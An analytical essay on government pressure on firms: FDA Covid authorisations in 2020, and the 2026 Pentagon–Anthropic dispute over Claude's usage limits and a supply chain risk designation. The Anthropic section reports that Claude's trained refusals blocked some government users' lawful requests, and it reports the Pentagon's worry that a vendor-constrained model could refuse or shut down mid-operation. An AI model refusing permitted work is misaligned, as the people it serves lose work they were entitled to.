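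In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay would endanger lives. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, wants major reforms first, such as a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

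If Congress does nothing, collection under the current approval will end on 17 March 2027, and the government will generally need individual FISA orders again. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order might lawfully cover interception abroad. If it also covered messages held by American companies, those companies would have to decide, as the telephone companies did in 2001, whether to help on the president's authority alone.

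## Vaccine makers in 2020: a safety regulator under crisis pressure

The telephone and internet companies gave the government data, and most of the disputes were about whether the government had a right to it. In 2020 the US government wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, which companies could not distribute until a safety regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had assessed it. That year the FDA authorised two treatments on weak evidence while the president was promoting them. A few weeks later, under the same commissioner, it resisted the White House over vaccines.

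### A joint operation with the Pentagon

The government treated the pandemic partly as a security emergency. On 15 May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department ran together. Its goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

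Much of this money bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July, for example, Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the FDA allowed the vaccine's use. Other companies also received money for trials and factories, so they could start large-scale production while trials were still running. They did not have to skip any tests to do this, but the government would lose money if a vaccine failed.

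The military helped with construction and supplies. Army engineers oversaw building work at vaccine plants, and officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority over other customers on 18 supply contracts. The operation also requested 16 defence staff to work in quality control at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own people.

The companies also received legal immunity. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) lets the health secretary shield anyone who makes, distributes or administers emergency medical products from almost all injury claims. The secretary applied it to Covid-19 products from 4 February 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) explains that the only exception is death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". Even then, a manufacturer whose conduct the FDA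 regulates is protected unless the government has already taken enforcement action against it. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering, and courts cannot review its decisions.

Unlike the telephone companies' retroactive immunity, this protection was in place before anyone was hurt. For vaccines given to the public, it applied only if the FDA had approved or authorised them. Since patients had almost no way to sue, the FDA's decision became the main check on the companies.

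The FDA is part of HHS, so one department both promoted and judged the vaccines, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines, helped conceive Operation Warp Speed but soon withdrew to keep his reviewers separate from the programme, though no law required him to.

### The standard for emergency use

The FDA normally licenses a vaccine after a long review. In an emergency it can temporarily allow the use of an unlicensed product by issuing an emergency use authorisation. This power depends on a security finding. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary determined that the virus had a significant potential to affect "national security" or the health and security of Americans abroad. On 27 March he declared that circumstances justified the emergency use of drugs and vaccines.

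The FDA can then authorise a product if four conditions hold:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. It is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective".
3. Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

The second condition is easy to meet, and the law requires trial data only "if available". This makes some sense for a dying patient with no other treatment. But a vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, so the FDA asked for much more. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, with clear and compelling results. The vaccine had to prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, and the statistical margin of error could extend no lower than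 30 per cent. The FDA also wanted at least half the participants to be followed for two months or more after their last dose.

### Hydroxychloroquine and plasma

On 19 March 2020 President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited a 36-patient French study that scientists had widely criticised. The FDA authorised the drug for certain hospital patients on 28 March, the day after the health secretary's declaration. Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) reports that the decision relied on small studies.

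Better evidence soon counted against the drug. The FDA warned of heart rhythm problems on 24 April and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, eleven weeks after granting it. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel, described in August 2022 how White House officials then tried to reverse the withdrawal. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, had an aide draft a new application, which a Detroit hospital system submitted without revealing the aide's role. The FDA rejected it in August 2020. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner in 2020, told the panel that Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate.

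The second treatment was convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered from Covid-19. Since April the FDA had been collecting results from a national programme run by the Mayo Clinic. But every patient in the programme received plasma, so nobody could compare them with similar patients who didn't receive it. The director of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, thought the evidence was too weak to justify authorising the treatment.

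Trump reportedly wanted the FDA to authorise convalescent plasma as a Covid-19 treatment by 21 August, before the Republican convention opened on 24 August. On 22 August he accused the agency on Twitter of being part of the "deep state" and of stalling until after the election. The FDA authorised plasma the next day.

At a press conference that evening, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with Covid-19, plasma would have saved 35. The figure came from comparing patients who received plasma rich in antibodies with others who received weaker plasma, and it applied only to a subgroup. It was also a relative reduction, so if ten of every 100 patients would otherwise die, a 35 per cent cut in deaths would save three or four of them. Hahn apologised the next day without clearing his statement with the administration. HHS then told the FDA to cancel the contract of the consultant who had advised him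 to apologise. In January 2021 a large British randomised trial, RECOVERY, found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

The panel has stronger evidence on the attempt to revive hydroxychloroquine than on the original authorisation in March. Its emails show officials organising a campaign in June and July, but for March they show mainly enthusiasm from the president and television presenters. The FDA may have authorised the drug largely because doctors had nothing else to offer.

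### The two-month rule

In the summer, while vaccine companies were designing their final trials, the FDA began telling them about the two-month follow-up. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, who led its vaccine office, later defended the rule in "Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020). They explained that harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months would leave time to notice and assess them. The follow-up would also show whether protection was already fading. They acknowledged that an ordinary licence requires at least six months of safety data, but thought the pandemic justified less.

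In September the FDA sent its draft guidance to HHS and the White House for approval. By then it was clear that its 60-day rule would delay any authorisation until after the election on 3 November. Hahn told the House panel that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the rule. He refused to change the guidance, partly because he thought the press would find out and people would trust the vaccines less. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

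The FDA got around the delay on 6 October by putting the two-month criterion in an appendix to *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (FDA, 2020), the briefing papers it had to publish before a public meeting of its vaccine advisers on 22 October. Such papers usually appear a couple of days before a meeting, but these came out more than two weeks ahead (Lupkin, 2020, *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance*). Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance could go out.

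NHPR reported that two unnamed administration officials denied anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review. Their account is hard to reconcile with a 29 September email in which Marks complained that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

### The companies' pledge

On 8 September, while the guidance was still in draft, the chief executives of nine vaccine developers had signed a joint pledge. The companies included Pfizer, its German partner BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. They promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after showing that a vaccine was safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial that met the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA".

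KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* called the pledge an unusual joint move among competitors. The companies had little to fear from lawsuits, but they needed people to accept their vaccines. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated had fallen from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. The text of the pledge, in Pfizer's *COVID-19 vaccine maker pledge*, gives public confidence as its purpose.

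The joint pledge also addressed a problem that no company could solve alone, which was that each might have been tempted to apply early if it expected a rival to do so. Once all nine had publicly committed, the White House would have struggled to find a leading developer willing to apply before its trial was complete. But the pledge did not specify two months of follow-up. It left the requirements to the FDA, so it would have protected the public much less if the White House had succeeded in weakening them.

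Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, after its trial had reached a median follow-up of two months. On 10 December the FDA's outside advisers reviewed the data in a meeting that anyone could watch online. *Experts debate Pfizer COVID vaccine* (Ahmed, 2020) described this as a degree of openness that no other regulator matched. Eight people in the vaccine group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of about 95 per cent. Safety data from about 38,000 participants showed no serious problem that would prevent authorisation. The advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention.

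That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA would authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines "NOW", and the press reported that Meadows had threatened Hahn's job if the authorisation did not come that day. The FDA issued it that night. Since the FDA had already decided, the threat probably changed the timing by a few hours at most.

### Why the vaccine decision went differently

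The officials' character can't fully explain the contrast, because Hahn was commissioner throughout, and Marks, who defended the vaccine guidance, had also supplied the 35 per cent figure for plasma. The career scientists mattered, but they were more effective when they had a specific rule to defend.

The FDA had set that rule before any company had results, so anyone who wanted an earlier authorisation had to ask openly for less safety data. With plasma, officials argued about how much evidence was enough while the president waited for the answer, and they could cite little in the words "may be effective" to settle the question.

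Publishing the criterion on 6 October made interference even riskier, because anyone could now check whether a vaccine had met it, and the advisers would discuss the data in public. The FDA had held no public meeting of advisers before it authorised hydroxychloroquine or plasma. The embarrassment over plasma in August may also have made its officials more determined, and the companies more anxious to distance themselves from the White House.

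The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier decisions, because regulators can reasonably accept more uncertainty for a very sick patient than for a healthy person, and the FDA had less time to prepare in March. But neither point explains why the agency authorised plasma the day before a party convention.

### Did waiting cost lives?

Critics of the FDA, such as the economist Alex Tabarrok, argue that regulators worry too much about approving a harmful product and too little about people who die waiting for a good one. In early December more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. Even a small early supply for nursing homes could have saved lives.

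The two-month rule accounts for only part of the delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied eleven days later, so once the vaccine was known to work, the rule delayed it by at most eleven days. Critics can fairly add some time to this, because Pfizer had planned an earlier analysis, after 32 infections, but dropped it following talks with the FDA. The stronger criticism is of the FDA's review, which took three weeks after Pfizer applied, partly to prepare for the public meeting.

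Scarce supplies also limited what an earlier start could have achieved. A White House task force warned in a report, quoted in The Day's *FDA review confirms safety, efficacy of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine* (2020), that vaccines would not substantially reduce deaths until late spring, when 100 million high-risk people would have been immunised. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January.

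The benefit of the rule is harder to measure. Two months of follow-up could not reveal very rare harms, such as the clotting disorder that doctors linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine only after millions of people had received it. Some of the FDA's own advisers thought two months too short, according to the agency's slides (FDA, 2020). Krause and Gruber argued that cutting the period could destroy the credibility of any authorisation. Pew's figure recovered to 60 per cent in November, but the excellent trial results may explain that better than the rule does.

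### Custom and individuals

The protections of 2020 depended heavily on choices that officials could have made differently. The guidance was formally nonbinding. The FDA promised to consult its advisers in public, but it did not have to follow their advice, and it did not convene them before giving the Pfizer vaccine a full licence in August 2021. Hahn told the House panel that Congress should consider making the FDA independent of HHS, because he saw the department's power to reverse scientific decisions as a problem.

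Pressure also came from a Democratic administration. In August 2021, before the FDA had finished its review, President Biden's officials announced a plan to begin booster shots in September. Gruber and Krause announced their departures within two weeks. The record of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Ensuring Scientific Integrity at Our Nation's Public Health Agencies* (2022) includes a report, entered by a Republican member, titled "Top FDA Officials Resigned Over Biden's Booster Plan". The public advisory process still had some effect. The advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, and the FDA at first authorised them only for older people and others at high risk.

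The military partnership ended on schedule, contrary to what Higgs's ratchet would predict. HHS took over its work by the end of 2021, and GAO worried about the department losing the Pentagon's specialists. The legal immunity has lasted longer, and in December 2024 HHS extended it to the end of 2029.

In 2025 the FDA lost much of the experience it had relied on. Marks resigned in March after officials told him to resign or be fired. He accused the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, of wanting support for misinformation. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive vaccines, and chose their replacements. He said the old members had conflicts of interest and that a clean sweep would restore public trust. A different committee had reviewed the Pfizer vaccine,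 but the independence of the CDC's committee had rested on a similar custom. The White House had wanted scientists to move faster in 2020, whereas Kennedy doubted vaccines they had already endorsed.

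## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a vendor's limits on military use

Anthropic told the Pentagon that its AI model, Claude, must not run fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in a contract, whereas the vaccine makers in 2020 had promised to meet a standard that a regulator had set. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the limits, the company refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the declaration in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

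### Claude in military service

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security service vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had won one in June.

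The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of safeguard. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, software monitors how people use it and can intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. The military version, Claude Gov, had a weaker monitor that could not intervene and sent nothing back to Anthropic. Its usage policy was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

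Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after installation. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, the company would probably have found out only from a contractor or a journalist.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon insisted on an *all lawful uses term*, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no vendor limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

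Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human decision, given the harm a mistake could cause. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

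On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In that part of his memorandum, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

The Pentagon had meanwhile grown more suspicious of Anthropic. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that his company did not object to that use of Claude.

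Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to another Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law that gave vaccine makers priority for supplies in 2020, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with labelling its maker a supply chain risk.

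Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

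Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

A *supply chain risk designation* is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from covered contracts. The government had never applied the designation to a domestic company, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in its first ruling that March.

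Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours or days. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. A company serving the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

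Hegseth could threaten this because several companies were selling advanced AI models in 2026, whereas the Air Force had once depended on a single launch provider.

### What the other companies accepted

xAI had already accepted the all lawful uses standard for classified work before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth's post, and published part of the contract. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added within days that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

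These terms resemble Anthropic's limits but are narrower. The weapons clause forbids only what the government's own rules forbid, although OpenAI said the contract uses the version of those rules in force when it signed. The surveillance clause depends on the word "intentionally", which could allow surveillance that picks up Americans by accident.

OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its own safety filters and run the models only in the cloud. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". But a company that runs its own filters has at least as much practical power over the model as one that relies on a contract clause it cannot enforce. If OpenAI described the deal accurately, the Pentagon let OpenAI keep a degree of technical control that it claimed to fear Anthropic having.

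Google's classified agreement, which the press reported in April, allows "any lawful government purpose". It reportedly states that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with more suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Most of these contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them properly.

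### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it worried that hostile actors would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has broader wording. Congress sent all challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

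| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security is urgent |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
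| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hacking. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she found no basis to suspect it would secretly sabotage its product. The Pentagon's explanation had also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk of a future version arriving with hidden changes. By the end, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

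The Pentagon had skipped safeguards as well. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to six committees did not discuss any.

On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, and Lin decided that it had not done so.

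Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, and they conceded that no statute supported it. They had already contradicted Hegseth's post by telling the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

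Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and it could have stopped using Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed with her that national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

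### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Washington court had been more cautious from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

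Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He relied on Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it minor. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

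The central question was what "manipulate" means. Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, he accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, training a model to decline a task can count as manipulating it to "deny" its function. Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever.

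He also accepted the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice. The 2018 act normally gives a company notice and a chance to reply before exclusion. Anthropic got the supporting documents on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority saw no harm in the missing notice because the company had by then made its case and lost. That reasoning makes the right to advance notice easy to ignore, because an official who has already announced a decision is unlikely to reverse it when the company objects.

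The majority agreed that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is constitutionally protected speech. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

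### Why the courts disagreed

The disagreement stems partly from the different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 act covers more people and more kinds of conduct. A judge could think, without contradiction, that Anthropic was not an "adversary" but that it might still "manipulate" its product.

The courts split over free speech even though both applied the same First Amendment to the same events, so the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and Hegseth acted only after the refusal, which supports the majority. But the government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said, which counts against the majority. If the government really feared this, accepting the contract term would not have removed the danger,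 and the refusal cannot fully explain the designation.

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the broadest measures. Banning Claude from a civilian agency's website, or forbidding a military caterer from using it, did nothing to protect weapons systems. The narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems is easier to explain as a contract dispute, although the Pentagon could have just ended the contract if it only wanted a different supplier.

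### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request.

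Legal commentators have taken up Henderson's point about the wording. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court, which had not yet decided, would rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

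For now, Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the designation under the 2018 act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Even so, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, in April.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Under it, no vendor may be able to disable or alter a fielded AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that show a pattern of contrary conduct. The memorandum also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. (Later that month the government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's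 newest models, in a separate dispute.)

The first rule is reasonable because no army should depend on software that a supplier can switch off during a battle. The evidence before Lin indicated that Anthropic already complied, since it could not access a deployed model, and the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before using it.

The rule on ending contracts could apply more broadly, depending on what officials count as contrary conduct. Secretly altering a model would clearly qualify. If openly insisting on usage limits also qualifies, agencies could use routine contracting to do what Hegseth did with an emergency power. A written rule is still better than a social media post, because a company can read it before signing. Michaels, who wants governments to use formal legal process instead of informal pressure, would probably agree. But a president wrote this rule alone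 and can change it without anyone else's approval.

The Biden memorandum had the same weakness. Its companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the executive branch had set these limits on itself, the next president could withdraw the memorandum behind them without a vote in Congress.

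### Who should decide

The government's case is based on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a military programme, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Companies that sell missiles don't choose the targets. Amodei's two limits may sound moderate, but if suppliers are allowed to set conditions on lawful military action, another company could refuse to help defend a particular ally.

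Vague limits also cause practical trouble because someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance, perhaps during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that a Justice Department lawyer at the May appeal hearing called this "an operational veto" and warned that the model might contain restrictions unknown to the government. Katsas raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even a Lawfare article critical of Hegseth's response accepted that Claude posed real concerns about a vendor's reliability.

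These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons to punish its current one. An elected government has the right to decide how it fights, but it cannot rightfully force every company to help, at least until it invokes a law that requires them to.

Anthropic argues that limiting use to what is "lawful" offers little protection where there are few legal restrictions. No federal statute specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it. Privacy law has similar gaps. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine the records of millions of people, too many for an analyst to read, into a profile of each person. A contract term allowing all lawful uses would permit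 this unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

Anthropic also knows its product's weaknesses better than most customers do. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly an engineering judgement, like a manufacturer's refusal to certify an aircraft part for extra load. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office left fewer government testers to check that judgement, so a supplier's warning matters more.

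Rozenshtein, whose theory holds that technology firms can restrain surveillance by resisting it, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The dispute fits his theory in one respect, because Anthropic refused openly and sued, which brought a question that officials had been settling in private contracts into courts and newspapers. The telephone companies of 2001 had mostly agreed in secret. But Anthropic was the only leading supplier to refuse outright, and competitors soon took its place, so the Pentagon could keep the uses Anthropic objected to by buying models elsewhere.

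Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, its contract would not have provided public oversight. The company could have waived the limits at any time, as it had already waived most of the others. A citizen who suspected that the Pentagon was using Claude to watch Americans would have had no right to see the contract or enforce it. Anthropic itself could not see what the military was doing with the model.

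SWIFT won far stronger terms from the Treasury, but those were also private until the European Parliament's veto led to a public agreement. Congress could similarly write Anthropic's two limits into law, so that they applied to every supplier and did not depend on one company's principles.

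## Frontier model testing moves towards the security agencies

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about how the military could use a model it had already bought. Governments also test models before release to find out whether they could help someone break into a power grid or make a weapon. In 2023 Britain and the United States gave that job to small civilian institutes. In June 2026 President Trump put the director of the NSA in charge of using a secret test to decide which American models need special scrutiny for their hacking ability.

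### Two institutes and their new names

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, mainly to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the government. The US Commerce Department announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Both institutes tested models for dangerous abilities, researched ways to make AI safer and advised developers.

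In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". By October 2026 CAISI had a third name, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The mandate on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps much of the 2025 wording that the innovation policy group SSTI reproduced.

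| | Original mandate | Mandate after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| US: purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| US: risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| US: foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' models, including for back doors and foreign influence |
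| US: work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes with shared methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |
| UK: purpose | Avoid surprise from rapid advances in AI | Protect the country from serious AI risks with security implications |
| UK: risks | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control | Weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse |

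The work changed more gradually than the names. The old US institute created a taskforce on national security risks in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Defense Department and the NSA belonged to it from the start, and it was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

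The American institute mainly lost its work on fairness and individual rights. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions to research partners. The institute also assessed more Chinese models, and NIST lists several assessments of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The British institute kept more of its original programme. In July 2025, for example, it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

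### Testing by agreement

Neither institute could order a company to submit a model, so both relied on agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest safety improvements, but it could not delay a release. Late that year the US and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

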